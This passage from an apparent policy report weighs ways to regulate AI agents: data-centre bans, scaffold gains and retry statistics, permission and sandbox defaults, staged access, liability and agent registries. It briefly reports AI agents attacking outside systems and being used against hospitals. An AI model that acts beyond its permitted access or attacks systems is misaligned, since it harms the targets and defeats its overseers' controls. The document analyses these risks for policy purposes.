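Some people would go further and ban the construction of new data centres. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so a ban would be fairly easy to enforce and for other countries to verify. But some supporters think it would leave much of AI progress untouched. They divide an AI system into six layers: initial training, further training, inference compute, the scaffold, the text given to the model, and outside services designed for agents. A ban would mainly slow the first three. People could still improve the scaffold by writing a few hundred lines of code, which satellites can't detect.

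These supporters cite early evidence that instruction files written by people raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points. They also argue that good checking can make up for a weaker model. If an agent gets a task right half the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, two attempts will include a correct one

1 − 0.5² = 75 per cent

of the time, for about twice the cost. This assumes that the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, which ShellBench's results contradict. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 per cent of its attempts there, so three independent attempts should have included a success on 1 − 0.375³ ≈ 95 per cent of tasks. The actual figure was 75.1 per cent. An agent that fails a task once is often unable to do it at all.

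The main reply is that scaffolds improve little without new models, and most of the programming experiments described earlier support this claim. Supporters of the six-layer argument concede that the gains might level off at two or three times a model's current usefulness, and that large teams of agents may need smarter models to work well.

AISI found that more inference compute produced large gains on hacking tasks, even with fixed weights. A moratorium on data centres would limit those gains by keeping computing power scarce. A ban only on large training runs might have the opposite effect, since companies could use the idle chips to run more agents for longer. The ban would still delay the next model, and that delay matters most for harms that existing models can't cause, such as the design of new pathogens.

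### Rules that act on deployment itself

Permissions are the most direct way to control deployment, because an agent's maker can change the default settings for every user in one update. A law could require agents to ask before permanently deleting data, or to run untrusted code in a sandbox unless the owner chooses otherwise. OpenClaw 2.0 leaves its sandbox off by default, so the sandbox rule would require it to change whichever model it ran. OpenAI found that its models attacked outside systems far less often in the customer version of Codex, which suggests that the benefit could be large.

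US states have room to write rules for AI deployment. The federal draft that preceded FRONTIER did not directly cover most companies that deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). FRONTIER's July version would have let states keep regulating how people use and deploy AI, while overriding their rules for developers.

Official guidance is a less strict option. NIST began work on standards for agents in February, and the EU code suggests model identifiers, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. But many OpenClaw owners left their agents exposed to the internet, which is a reason to doubt that advice alone will do much. Secure default settings would also protect people who never read the guidance.

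Staged access slows the spread of an agent while defenders prepare. The EU code suggests limiting a model to vetted users and expanding access as monitoring shows how people use it. In the example, the AI company could let verified security firms keep using the scaffold with its model and block everyone else until hospitals had fixed the worst weaknesses. PHP's maintainers similarly gave their fix to large web hosts first.

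Liability can reach a firm that no regulator has heard of, and gives it a reason to test before publishing. But courts act slowly, and a three-person firm with $200,000 in the bank couldn't pay for $50 million in damage to hospitals. Making the large AI company liable as well would avoid the second problem, but the company might then restrict many harmless scaffolds to protect itself.

Registries would mostly help after an incident. The July version of FRONTIER would create a public list of large developers, which wouldn't include the scaffold's makers or its users. A victim could use a register of individual agents to find out whom to call. After Hugging Face cut off its attackers, OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents were its own. But criminals would leave the identifier off their agents.

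All these measures are weakest when the model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw the copies people already downloaded. Permission rules and liability would still influence careful firms, but the hospital would depend mostly on its own security against an attacker running the model on a private machine.
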